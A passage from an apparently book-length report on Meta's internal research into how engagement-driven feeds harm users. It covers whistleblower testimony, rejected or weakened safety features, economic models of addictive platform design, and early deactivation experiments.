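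In the internal discussion that December, a senior data scientist with a doctorate in neuroscience linked the findings to the company's engagement metrics. The scientist wrote that some users were clearly addicted and that "driving sessions incentivizes us to make our product more addictive" without giving people much more of value.

### Posts that users considered "bad for the world"

Sessions also determined the outcome of a ranking experiment. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) describe it in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, based on an internal summary posted that November. Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. Widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad, which alarmed some employees.

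Engineers used the answers to train a model that predicted which posts users would consider bad for the world, then ranked those posts lower in the feed. People saw less objectionable material, but they also opened Facebook less often. The summary read, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then lowered a larger set of posts, but by less. Facebook approved this weaker version, which left more objectionable posts in the feed than the first had but did not reduce sessions or time spent.

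The summary is unusually direct evidence of why a manager or team made a decision, because the people who ran the test wrote down the reasons at the time. Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne replied that the company never made a feed change "solely" because of its effect on time spent. His reply doesn't contradict the summary, since sessions can be the deciding factor even if staff also considered other things. The summary gives sessions as the only reason for abandoning the stronger version.

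Facebook also blocked or limited some proposals for reasons other than engagement. Employees wanted to notify people who had interacted with false news and send them to a fact-check, as Facebook already did for Covid-19 misinformation. They also built a model to find "hate bait", posts that stay within the rules but attract hateful comments. People who spoke to Roose and colleagues said policy executives blocked the notices and limited the model to Facebook groups because both would have mostly affected right-wing publishers or their readers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, disputed that account. He said the notices had been less effective than hoped and that trolls could have used the model to punish a page by flooding it with abuse.

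Facebook also temporarily gave more weight to the quality of news publishers after the 2020 election. Large mainstream outlets became more visible and highly partisan pages less so. Employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay, and Rosen answered the company had never planned to make the changes permanent.

### Fewer notifications

The notification experiment is the main case in which Meta waited long enough to see a drop in usage reverse. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes the company's data scientists, describes a trial in which Facebook sent people only a few notifications, chosen for relevance. At first people visited less. The team suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use Facebook more, so it continued the experiment for a year. Visits slowly recovered, and by the end they were using Facebook more than before the drop.

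As with YouTube's tabloid-style videos, a short launch test would have shown only the drop in use. Some decisions that seem to put use ahead of users' interests may therefore result from tests that end too soon. But this result may not apply to Daisy or the "bad for the world" posts, because nobody is known to have run those tests for a year.

Instagram found another way to send fewer notifications. Its older system chose notifications that people were likely to click, but some of those people would have opened the app anyway, so the notification only interrupted them. Meta (2022) reports that a newer model selected notifications that would change what a person did, and that it greatly reduced the number sent with no decline in engagement. The notifications users still received were those most likely to bring them back to the app.

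Meta chose to publish both results, in which users' interests and the company's agreed, but not Mercury. Anyone who relied on the company's publications would have concluded that these interests conflict less often than its internal files suggest.

Half of Facebook's daily users on Android and a third on iPhone opened the app by tapping a notification, according to an internal document. The Washington State Attorney General quoted another internal document stating that smartphone notifications "caused inattention and hyperactivity among teens". Since 2017, employees had been proposing a way to silence notifications during school or sleep. Instagram released Quiet Mode in 2023 as an optional setting, and 0.26% of users turned it on. A former employee who worked on it testified that concern about growth and usage had led to a less protective version.

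### Which fixes shipped

Meta rejected some remedies outright, but more often it shipped a version that few people would use or that had little effect.

| Proposed change | Decision | Reason recorded or given |
|---|---|---|
| Hide like counts on Instagram | Optional setting, 2021 | Lower revenue and use; mixed views among users |
| Hide like counts on Facebook | Dropped, 2020 | Not a top concern for most users |
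| Rank "bad for the world" posts lower | Weaker version approved, 2020 | Fewer sessions |
| Send fewer, more relevant notifications | Tested for a year, result publicized | Higher satisfaction and, eventually, more use |
| Remind people to take a break | Optional setting, 2021 | A default might reduce growth and be hard to withdraw |
| Silence notifications at set times | Optional setting, 2023 | Concern about growth and usage, by one employee's account |
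| Ban beauty filters | Rejected | "Paternalistic" |

Take a Break is a reminder that suggests people stop after 20 minutes. Staff knew that most users never look for such settings and wanted to test turning it on automatically for new teenage users. Managers did not allow the test. They regarded turning the reminder on by default as a "one-way door" because withdrawing a safety feature "looks really bad". The team also planned to disregard any version that materially hurt growth, engagement or revenue.

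Meta expected more than 99% of teenagers not to use the optional version of the reminders, and adoption reached only 0.45%. When Meta launched the feature, it announced that over 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them. Both figures can be true, since the 90% figure covers only the few teenagers who had turned the reminders on.

The decision to keep face-altering filters is the clearest one that metrics alone cannot explain. In 2019 employees proposed disabling the filters, and Mosseri, several other senior executives and outside advisers supported the proposal. Zuckerberg refused and called the concerns paternalistic. His objection was about users' freedom, a view people can sincerely hold. Margaret Gould Stewart, the vice president of product design, accepted the decision but wrote, "I don’t think it’s the right call given the risks".

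Concern about growth and engagement was a more consistent obstacle to features that would have changed how much people used the apps. One witness testified that it was "generally pretty difficult to make safety changes that might impact growth". A researcher who proposed a chronological feed, which teenagers had repeatedly asked for, was told that it would lower engagement. The company had guardrail metrics that limited how much a ranking change could worsen safety, but the limits in one technical document were 0.24% for teenagers and only 0.1% for users in general. The limit for teenagers may have been looser because safety is harder to measure precisely in a smaller group, but it allowed more harm to the users whom Meta's own surveys had found to be worse off.

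An internal document quoted by the law firm Lieff Cabraser said the approach to endless scrolling was to "give people control, but not in a way that hurts" metrics. The lawyers supplied the word "engagement" to describe those metrics. A control that works for people who want to use an app less will nearly always reduce the minutes or sessions the app counts, at least at first. Under that rule, managers were most likely to approve tools that hardly anyone used.

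## The leaks and the industry's response, 2021–2025

The public first learned of much of this research from two former Facebook employees, who took their evidence to reporters and Congress. In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on Frances Haugen's documents, and in November 2023, Arturo Béjar testified about Instagram's surveys. Haugen wanted outsiders to be able to check the company's research, while Béjar wanted the company to publish what users reported and give teenagers better ways to complain.

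### Haugen's documents

Haugen had managed Facebook's work on civic misinformation and later joined its counterespionage team. In October 2021 she told a Senate subcommittee that Zuckerberg had built an organization in which "the metrics make the decision", according to the hearing transcript, *Protecting Kids Online* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2023). She did not think Facebook had ever set out to build something destructive. She said the growth teams worked separately from the teams that studied harm, so new growth projects regularly undid safety measures that other employees had fought for.

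Some of Haugen's examples concerned teenagers. Employees had tested whether Instagram could lead a user from healthy recipes to posts promoting anorexia, and found that it could. In internal research, 5–6% of 14-year-olds said both that they could not control their use and that it was harming their health or schoolwork. Haugen thought the true share was higher, because teenagers must recognize a problem before they can report it. She also recalled that about 87% of spending to combat misinformation went to English, the language of only about 9% of users.

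Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, had told the same subcommittee a few days earlier that the research was "not a bombshell". The company released two studies and disputed the Journal's account of them.

In her written testimony, *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), Haugen asked for "full access to data for research not directed by Facebook". She pointed out that independent scientists had been able to test tobacco companies' claims about filtered cigarettes, but nobody outside Facebook could check its claims about the feed. She thought that changing Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from most lawsuits over users' posts, would not be enough on its own. But she told the senators that Facebook would probably stop ranking by engagement if the law made the company responsible for its ranking decisions.

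Haugen's claim that Facebook "consistently" put profit ahead of safety went further than her own experience. She had not worked on several of the subjects senators asked about, including how much money teenagers brought in, so her testimony on them is only as reliable as the documents. She was more careful about causes in *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen* (2021), which she gave to a House subcommittee that December. She wrote that Facebook "may not cause all of these problems" but had made them worse.

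### Béjar's surveys

Béjar was an engineering director at Facebook until 2015. ABC 17 News' *Execs ignored the damage Instagram does to teens, Meta whistleblower tells Congress* reports that he returned as a consultant in 2019 after his daughter received unwanted sexual advances and, he said, Facebook did nothing about her reports. In 2021 he emailed Zuckerberg and other executives the results of BEEF, the survey in which about half of Instagram's users reported a bad experience in the previous week.

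The most disturbing result was about sexual advances to users aged 13 to 15. NDTV gives two figures: 24.4% of those who had reported a bad experience and 13% of everyone surveyed in that age group. Béjar's written testimony, quoted by Rappler, instead presents 13% as the research team's later revision of a higher estimate. The 13% figure, which covers a single week, is safer to use.

Béjar wanted Meta to let teenagers mark content as "not for me" and to train its other systems on their answers. Fortune (2023) reports that he did not expect his reforms to reduce revenue much. That is plausible for measures against unwanted messages, which few recipients value, but less plausible for changes like Project Daisy, which lowered both revenue and use. If he was right, lost revenue alone cannot explain why Meta did not act on his proposals. Meta itself had argued that its incentives on safety matched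 its users', because people do not want to see harmful material.

He also told senators that some safety features were "kind of a placebo" to satisfy the press and regulators, according to Michigan Public (2023). The description fits the reminders and quiet periods that fewer than 1% of users turned on.

### What Zuckerberg told the Senate

In written testimony for a hearing on January 31, Zuckerberg (2024) wrote that existing research "has not shown a causal link" between social media and worse mental health in young people. He cited a National Academies of Sciences report that had reviewed more than 300 studies. He also listed tools for teenagers, including reminders that they had been scrolling for a while or that it was late.

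The report he cited was a serious review of published research, and Project Mercury's pilot does not refute his statement about young people. But Meta had not published the pilot, so the senators could not ask about it. Lawyers made the result public in 2025. Haugen's request for data addressed this problem, because outside researchers could have used the data to continue the work.

### Whether studying harm invites blame

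The Journal's articles led Zuckerberg to ask his senior managers in September 2021 whether the company should stop studying mental health harms to its users, as Hughes and Swift report in *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (2026). He then suggested to Sheryl Sandberg and Nick Clegg that the company do less of this research and remarked that Apple did not seem to study such problems, according to 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research*.

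Apple was a poor comparison because it does not run a large social feed and so had less to study. But Zuckerberg had identified a real incentive to avoid measuring harm, since doing so creates documents that an employee can leak or a court can demand. Before the leaks, a bad finding mostly put pressure on managers to spend money or accept lower usage. Afterward, it could also end up in the news or be used as evidence at trial.

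Béjar's main proposal would have weakened that incentive. He wanted to require Zuckerberg to disclose survey results about harm on every earnings call. If a law required all large platforms to ask the same questions and publish the answers, no platform could look better by not asking.

Clegg responded to outside criticism by pressing for action. In August 2021, before the Journal's series, he warned Zuckerberg that politicians in the United States, Britain, the European Union and Australia were worried about the products' effects on young people's mental health. The emails that Senator Richard Blumenthal's office released contain no reply, although the Harvard paper on youth harms describes Zuckerberg turning down a request for more investment that month. Clegg tried again in November with a smaller proposal, and Fortune (2024) found no sign that anyone approved it. He deserves credit for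 returning to the subject after the leaks had made it more dangerous for the company, though political pressure was clearly part of his argument.

There was also a business case for continuing the research, as the year-long notification experiment had shown.

### Research on virtual reality

Meta did not stop the research, but employees disagree with the company about how much freedom the researchers had. Jason Sattizahn, who studied virtual reality there, was one of six current and former employees who gave Congress sworn statements and thousands of pages of documents. He testified to the Senate in 2025 and later answered further questions in writing.

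In his answers to *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn writes that lawyers reviewed research on sensitive subjects at every stage. After Haugen's disclosures, he writes, they edited the results of nearly every report he published internally. They told him that some studies could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data. When researchers objected, he writes, lawyers warned them that following legal advice was the only way to avoid "negative outcomes" for themselves.

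The sharpest dispute concerns an interview in which a mother discussed sexual harm to her child, who was under 13. Sattizahn accuses Meta of erasing the data. Meta spokesperson Dani Lever said privacy rules require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without verified parental consent. Sattizahn replied that the mother had consented and the researchers had not interviewed the child or collected identifying details.

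Meta denied that lawyers edit results, and Lever described the whistleblowers' material as "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". Andy Stone, another spokesperson, said the company had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Sattizahn does not dispute that the studies took place and says the whistleblowers did many of them. Approving that many studies is incompatible with a general ban, which he had not alleged, but lawyers could still have steered researchers away from questions with damaging answers. Lawyers have good reasons to review research about children and abuse, but rewriting the findings is much harder to justify.

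Sattizahn also linked gaps in Meta's data to engagement. Meta intended its headsets for people aged 10 and over, yet documents he shared indicated that 80–90% of users in some virtual rooms were younger. He writes that a research director told him Meta did not collect better data on age because it would then probably have to remove many accounts, and engagement would fall.

### What changed in the products

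Platforms did add some protections for teenagers. In 2024 Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, which automatically turn on protections, including muting notifications overnight. For teenagers, this reversed the earlier practice of making such tools optional. TikTok says its teen accounts have more than 50 preset safety features. These defaults work only if the platform knows which users are teenagers, and Sattizahn says Meta's age data is unreliable.

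Meta also showed people less political content for several years. When it launched Threads, its rival to X, in 2023, Adam Mosseri said that any engagement or revenue politics and hard news might bring was not worth the scrutiny and negativity. In January 2025, Meta began showing more political posts again. Facebook also changed its ranking to use survey answers, but it began doing this, and made its first cuts to political content, before Haugen came forward.

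The measures Meta used to judge its products changed less. Sessions were still the main measure in the Instagram feed tests that Meta engineers described in 2026. Meanwhile, Meta had invested heavily in Reels, the short recommended videos that Instagram introduced in 2020 to compete with TikTok.

### Insiders describe the race with TikTok

In March 2026 the BBC published accounts from more than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders, which MyJoyOnline republished. One was a former Meta engineer, whom the BBC calls Tim, whose team had worked to reduce "borderline" posts, which are harmful but legal, such as misogyny and conspiracy theories. He said a senior vice president decided to stop limiting such posts if users were engaging with them. Managers told the team this was because the share price was down, and Tim remembered people looking for another 2% or 3% of revenue in the next quarter.

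Meta replied that "any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong". This does not fully answer Tim's complaint that managers had relaxed a limit. A feed that ranks by engagement will then show more borderline posts, even if nobody intends to promote them. However, Tim is anonymous, and the BBC cites no document recording the decision.

The evidence about Reels is better. Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, gave the BBC an internal paper comparing comments on Reels with those on Instagram's main feed. Bullying and harassment were 75% more prevalent on Reels, hate speech 19% more and violence or incitement 7% more. These are relative differences, so they don't show how common such comments were. Brandon Silverman, whose monitoring company Facebook bought in 2016, remembered safety teams struggling to hire a few people while the Reels team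 received 700. According to the BBC, Meta had refused to fund two child safety specialists and 10 people to work on elections.

TikTok engineers changed the recommendation software almost every week to gain market share. Ruofan Ding, who worked on it from 2020 to 2024, said the engineers saw each post only as an ID number and relied on safety teams to remove harmful ones. He noticed more borderline posts appearing after users had been browsing for a while.

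A member of TikTok's safety staff showed the BBC an internal complaints system. It ranked a case about a politician who had been compared to a chicken above a complaint from a 16-year-old in Iraq about sexualized images that purported to show her. TikTok called the claims "fabricated" and said dedicated teams handle child safety cases separately. If so, one team's priorities may not reflect how quickly the company dealt with such cases overall. But court records suggest that disagreement about the severity of harms extended beyond one team. McQue (2026), in *TikTok staff raised child safety alarms*, quotes an executive who had fought for months with "people who didn't think the harms are severe enough".

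### How Meta settled conflicts between its aims

Meta describes its purpose differently to different audiences. It offers advertisers engaged users, promises governments and voters that it will protect democratic debate, and assures users and parents that it cares about their well-being. Separate teams work on these aims and use different evidence. Growth teams look at visits and revenue, election teams at voter turnout and the quality of information, and well-being teams at surveys and experiments.

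The aims rarely had equal weight when they conflicted. To protect engagement metrics, Facebook had limited how much it changed its handling of reshares and of posts rated "bad for the world", and Motyl described a similar imbalance at Reels. Safety staff there could not introduce a protection unless the teams running Reels agreed. Those teams had reason to refuse changes that would hurt their metrics because, he said, "toxic stuff gets more engagement than non-toxic".

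Sociologists use the term decoupling for a gap between an organization's public commitments and its working decisions. It can happen without anyone lying, because an employee who writes about well-being may believe every word and have no authority over the feed. The safety and well-being teams did much of the research that Haugen and Béjar later disclosed, so they were not only for show.

Most of the known disputes became public through leaks and lawsuits, which probably overrepresent the ones that safety teams lost. Engagement did not always take priority. When deciding how to handle politics on Threads, for example, Mosseri judged that the extra use was not worth the criticism it would bring the company.

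## Why a firm keeps a metric it knows to be harmful

From 2021 on, economists and computer scientists published several explanations of why a company might keep an engagement metric after its own staff had linked it to harm. The simplest is that the company earns less when people use its product less. Another applies even to a company that wants only to please its users, and a third applies to companies that would all earn more if they stopped competing for people's time.

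### What a minute is worth

A company that sells advertising earns the product of four quantities:

advertising revenue = users × minutes per user × ads per minute × price per ad

The first three together give the number of ads people see. Meta reported that this number rose 12% in 2025 and the average price per ad rose 9%. Multiplying 1.12 by 1.09 gives 1.22, which matches the 22% growth in Meta's revenue, to $200.97 billion. Advertising brought in $196.2 billion of that, according to PPC Land.

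Suppose a change to the feed makes people spend 1% less time on Meta's apps. If the other three quantities stay the same, the company shows 1% fewer ads and loses about $2 billion a year. Its staff and data centers still cost nearly the same, so most of the loss comes out of profit. A manager who proposes the change must argue that the benefit to users is worth that much, usually without a dollar figure for it.

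Growth in use is just as valuable. The Daily Journal reports that jurors in the 2026 Los Angeles trial saw internal "milestones" in which the average Instagram user's daily time grew from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable and denied that the figures reflected an effort to maximize scrolling. The milestones may have been projections rather than targets, but growth of that size would give the company 15% more time to show ads.

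Revenue does not always follow use so closely. A company can show more ads per minute, and people don't seem to mind much. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social media advertising loads as prices*, gave 1,810 American Facebook users a browser extension. It hid 82% of the ads for one group, who spent only 6% more time on the site. Still, a company that maximizes profit will already have added ads until more would not raise profit, so it can't count on showing more ads to recover all the revenue it loses when use falls. Lower use may also make ads scarcer and raise their price.

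Revenue also depends on how people use the product. When Facebook turned ranking almost completely off in 2018, engagement fell but revenue rose, because people scrolled past more ads. In the Project Daisy tests, Instagram's revenue fell by a larger percentage than time spent, although the revenue estimate was imprecise. The $2 billion figure therefore gives a rough idea of how much money is at stake, but it can't be used to forecast the effect of any particular change.

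### Users with inconsistent preferences

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) leave out profit and imagine a platform that tries to make its users as happy as possible but can see only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of potato chips because the guests keep eating, even though some of them wish the host would take it away.

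In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self gets an average benefit *v* from each item in the feed and gives up *W*, the value of doing something else. After each item there is a probability *q* that this self is still interested. But there is also a probability *p* that an item tempts the impulsive self to view the next one, whether or not the reflective self has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness". If the user visits at all, the averages are:

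items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit that the reflective self wants. The second covers the items viewed afterward, which bring no benefit and still cost time. With invented values of v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the results are:

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
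| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| Higher | 0, because the user stays away | 0 |

A platform that tracks only engagement will keep making its content more tempting until the user gets nothing out of the visit. If it goes any further, the user quits "cold turkey", and the company gets no warning because use didn't decline beforehand.

Longer visits can also come from better content. If *q* rises instead of *p*, the user stays longer and benefits more, but the company cannot tell which has happened from the length of the visit alone. Some changes make content both more tempting and more valuable, and these can raise the user's benefit at first and then lower it.

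Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's judgment as what the user really wants, which not everyone will accept. They also assume that people can predict how a visit will go and stay away if it isn't worth it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found in *Digital Addiction* (2021) that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems. Such users might keep returning to an app that leaves them worse off, so the sudden exit that would alert the company might never happen.

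### Habit and self-control

The same economists ran the experiment behind that finding in 2020, with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook ads. An app recorded the time participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, describes the experiment and defines addiction as a combination of habit, in which use today increases use later, and poor self-control, in which people fail to cut down as planned.

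To measure habit, the researchers paid one group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. To measure self-control, the researchers let another group set daily limits that took effect the next day and that users usually could not override immediately. The limits were optional, but 89% of the group used them, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, participants would have paid $4.20 to keep the limit-setting tool for three weeks.

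Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate a model of how people choose their screen time. They concluded that self-control problems, made worse by habit, caused 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

If the same share applied to Meta's apps and revenue were proportional to time spent, about $60 billion of the company's 2025 revenue would come from time that people had not planned to spend. This estimate is very rough because the sample was not representative, and the experiment included other companies' products and predates much of the growth in short videos. But it suggests why a company would hesitate to offer an effective limit.

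Fewer than 1% of users turned on Meta's optional tools, such as Quiet Mode and break reminders. The 89% figure also casts doubt on the idea that this low adoption shows people do not want limits. Surveys in the experiment guided participants through setting limits, and most accepted. Allcott and colleagues think that offering the feature without this guidance would have had a smaller effect, so the way a company presents a tool probably explains part of the gap in adoption.

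### Staying because others stay

Some people want to leave an app, but only if everyone else leaves too. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) defines a "product market trap" as a product that people feel pressure to use because others use it, though they would prefer it did not exist. As more people join, those outside miss more news and invitations. Eventually, joining is better than staying out, even for someone who was happiest before the app existed.

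The researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The students had a reason to answer honestly because they knew that the researchers might later make a randomly chosen offer and would hold them to their answers.

| Average answer for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted to leave while others stayed | $55 | $47 |
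| Payment users wanted if the researchers also asked other participants to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for all participants on campus to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| The same, averaged over users and nonusers | $43 | $9 |

A student who wanted $55 to give up TikTok on their own might therefore pay to have it disappear from campus. Users who wished a platform would disappear most often gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying (40% for TikTok and 76% for Instagram).

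The case is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, where only 46% of users put a negative value on the app's presence on campus. The students' direct answers suggest the opposite, since 57% of Instagram users but only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app. On both measures, many students used an app they would rather not have around. The findings may not apply to older adults or children. However, the method doesn't produce the same result for every popular app, since only 5% of students wanted a world without Maps, the comparison app.

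An ordinary A/B test cannot detect such a trap. It changes the app for randomly chosen individuals while nearly all their friends continue as before, which is the situation in the table's first row. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, make the same criticism of standard economic measures of consumer benefit, which hold everyone else's use fixed.

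### Rivals that compete for the same hours

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) works out when competition between platforms makes matters worse, even though users of an unpleasant app could move to a better one. Each platform in the model is free, earns more the longer people use it, and chooses how addictive to be. A more addictive service is less worth joining but harder to stop using. The consumer sees this in advance, decides which services to join, and then divides limited attention among them.

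If attention is scarce, a monopolist gains nothing from addictive design, because the consumer would give it all her available time anyway. Two rivals can each take time from the other, so both become more addictive. The total time stays the same, and the consumer is worse off. In Ichihashi and Kim's illustrative formula, a consumer who has 0.6 units of attention gets a net benefit of about 0.15 with one platform and 0.11 with two. If attention is plentiful, the consumer is better off with two platforms. A monopolist can then make its service so addictive that it is barely worth joining, while a firm with a rival would risk losing users to the other service.

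The first result assumes that a monopolist leaves out addictive features when it gains nothing from them, which is reasonable if they cost anything to build. When these features are expensive enough, competing platforms build more of them than is good even for their own profits. A common limit would raise all their profits, but no platform can safely adopt it alone. A legal cap on the time people may spend could also help, because it reduces what each platform can gain by being more addictive.

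It is uncertain how strongly social media companies draw users' time from each other. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues changed Facebook's ads and found little movement between Facebook and competing platforms such as X and Reddit. However, changing ads is a weak test of what happens when a rival introduces a more absorbing feed.

### Would subscriptions solve the problem?

Charging users directly can remove the incentive that advertising gives platforms to increase the time people spend on them. Ichihashi and Kim find that platforms choose no addictiveness when their only income is a price that does not depend on use. But consumers are sometimes better off with free services. Addictive rivals can be a valuable alternative for someone who refuses one platform, so each platform may have to offer more to attract users.

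Two recent papers disagree about advertising, partly because they study different harms. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) divides users into those who understand how misleading targeted ads can be and those who trust them too much. The platform shows many ads to the trusting users, who buy too much of the advertised product. Their demand raises its price, which also hurts the other users. Everyone is worse off than with subscriptions, and competition between platforms does not fully solve the problem.

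Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in simulations based on their Facebook experiment, where advertising earns about as much profit as subscriptions and leaves users better off, because people are far more sensitive to a monthly fee than to ads. When the simulated users could choose, only about 17% paid for a version without ads.

Neither paper settles whether subscriptions would produce a healthier feed. Acemoglu and colleagues fix the time each person spends on the platform, so no company in their model can gain by making the feed harder to leave. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hold the quality of the content constant, although they acknowledge that pursuing engagement can favor toxic posts. A subscription business also needs people to renew, so it too has a reason to care how often they return.

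### Fast gains and slow harms

A company's launch test measures almost at once how a change affects use. But harm to sleep or mood may take months or years to develop, and the company has to ask people about it.

Small increases in harm are also very hard to detect. Suppose a change raises the share of users with severe problematic use from 3.1%, the figure in Facebook's 2018 survey, to 3.2%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 480,000 completed surveys in each of two groups (by a standard formula, 16 × 0.031 × 0.969 ÷ 0.001²). Together, the two groups would include four times as many people as answered Instagram's large 2021 survey of bad experiences. Yet the same increase across Meta's 3.58 billion daily users would mean about 3.6 million more people with severe problematic use.

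Pay can also give managers a reason to keep a harmful metric, even if nobody wants the harm. If a team's bonus depends on this year's sessions, as former Meta scientist Joshua Simons testified, its manager loses money immediately by approving a safer feed and may have changed jobs before any benefit appears.

A firm may also require stronger evidence to block a feature than to launch one that increases use. Zuckerberg testified that he sets a "high bar" for blocking tools that let people express themselves, and that the evidence against Instagram's beauty filters did not meet it. According to Education Week, the plaintiff's lawyer said all 18 outside experts Meta consulted had raised concerns. Instagram's engineers could launch a ranking change for a gain of less than a tenth of a percent in sessions. Protecting expression is a serious reason for a high standard, but that reason doesn't apply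 to every feature that increases use.

Zuckerberg can outvote Meta's other shareholders if they want different priorities, because he holds a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have a similar arrangement at Alphabet, YouTube's parent company. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), Zuckerberg personally decided what Facebook would do in Vietnam, where defending critics of the government could have endangered more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

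Voting control explains who can make such decisions better than it explains what they decide. A founder whom investors cannot remove is unusually free to accept lower profits for the sake of users. Outside shareholders, who would share in any loss, might have pressed even harder for growth.

### When others bear the cost

Parents, schools and health services bear much of the cost when an app harms a teenager. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. Suppose a feature earns a company $100 million and causes $150 million of harm. If the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, it still expects a profit of $85 million. If it expected to pay for all the harm, it would expect to lose $50 million.

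For years, Section 230 kept platforms' expected legal payments low in the United States by blocking most lawsuits over what users posted. Plaintiffs have since tried to get around the law by suing over product design. Facebook used engagement ranking in countries where Section 230 does not apply, so the law cannot be the whole explanation, though many of those countries also limited platforms' liability for users' posts.

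Documents reported by Horwitz and Tham for Reuters show Meta staff weighing the cost of policing scam ads more strictly against the fines governments might impose. According to Fortune (2025), the company set a "guardrail" that limited how much revenue it would give up to act against suspicious advertisers to 0.15% of the total, about $135 million. At the time, it was earning $3.5 billion every six months from ads that carried a "higher legal risk".

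Search Engine Journal reports that Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue forecast and was not a strict limit. The documents also record plans to reduce income from scams over time. Because the documents concern advertisers, not the ranking of posts, they are evidence of how the company thought about legal costs in one part of its business.

### The argument that use reveals value

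Economists normally infer what people value from what they choose, a principle called revealed preference. In *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, apply this principle to social media. They argue that engagement is a strong sign that people get real value from a post, and that a company has to keep its platform enjoyable if it wants the platform to last. They add that Instagram also uses surveys and refuses to recommend some sensational posts, however much engagement they attract.

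There is good evidence that people value these products, even though some use them more than they would like. About 90% of the student users in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment wanted to be paid to give up their app while others stayed on it. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at roughly $20 billion a year in the United States, but cite estimates that a single platform provides its users with benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion.

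The argument is weaker as a defense of maximizing use. In the Los Angeles trial, Zuckerberg said that people use valuable things more, and Lanier asked whether they also use addictive things more. Zuckerberg replied, "I'm not sure what to say to that," and added that he did not think it applied. Whether or not Instagram is addictive, the question undermines the inference from use to value, because either value or addiction could increase use.

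Long-term retention is a better test than minutes or clicks, since people have more chance to reconsider between visits than between posts. But it is a low standard. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people keep returning as long as a visit is worth slightly more than nothing. Students in a trap keep returning because their friends do. The average return rate can also stay high while a small group suffers serious harm. Retention falls when many people dislike a product enough to leave and are able to, so it reflects some bad products, but not all the harms Meta's researchers studied.

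### Which explanations fit the documents

The reason with the most direct support is that lower use hurts the firm. Facebook's staff recorded that they weakened the "bad for the world" change because sessions fell, and revenue and use both counted against Project Daisy. Monika Bickert, the company's head of policy management, said in 2021, "We do not and we have not prioritized engagement over safety" (Fortune, 2021). Her denial is hard to reconcile with those records, though it would also be wrong to say that the company prioritized engagement over safety in every decision.

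The honest mistake that Kleinberg and colleagues describe fits YouTube in 2012 better than it fits Facebook in 2020. YouTube equated longer viewing with satisfaction. By the end of 2020, Facebook had its surveys of problematic use and a warning from one of its data scientists about trying to increase sessions. Some Facebook managers may still have believed that use and value went together, but the company had the evidence to question that belief.

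Those surveys also support the self-control explanation, although they do not measure how much of the company's revenue came from unwanted use. The evidence for rivalry comes from several periods. Meta pushed to increase the time teenagers spent on its apps when Snapchat was overtaking Instagram, and later assigned many staff to Reels to catch up with TikTok. This fits Ichihashi and Kim's account, in which companies take users' time from each other, but a company without rivals would also want more use as long as people had time to spare.

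The collective trap has the least support in Meta's own research. The company's known surveys asked people how the apps affected them, but not whether they would prefer that everyone left. Managers could not have learned this from how often users returned, and a company has little commercial reason to ask.

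## Outside experiments on feeds, 2018–2026

Social media could harm people even without engagement ranking, since harassment, lost sleep and envy of friends can all occur in a feed that shows the newest posts first. Outside researchers have therefore had to separate the effects of using social media from the effects of ranking posts by engagement. They study use by paying people to leave an app, and ranking by changing which posts people see while they keep using the app.

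### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two other economists ran a deactivation experiment, the same kind of study as Project Mercury, with about 1,700 Facebook users before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who deactivated their accounts for four weeks scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being, a gain that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. They also became less politically polarized.

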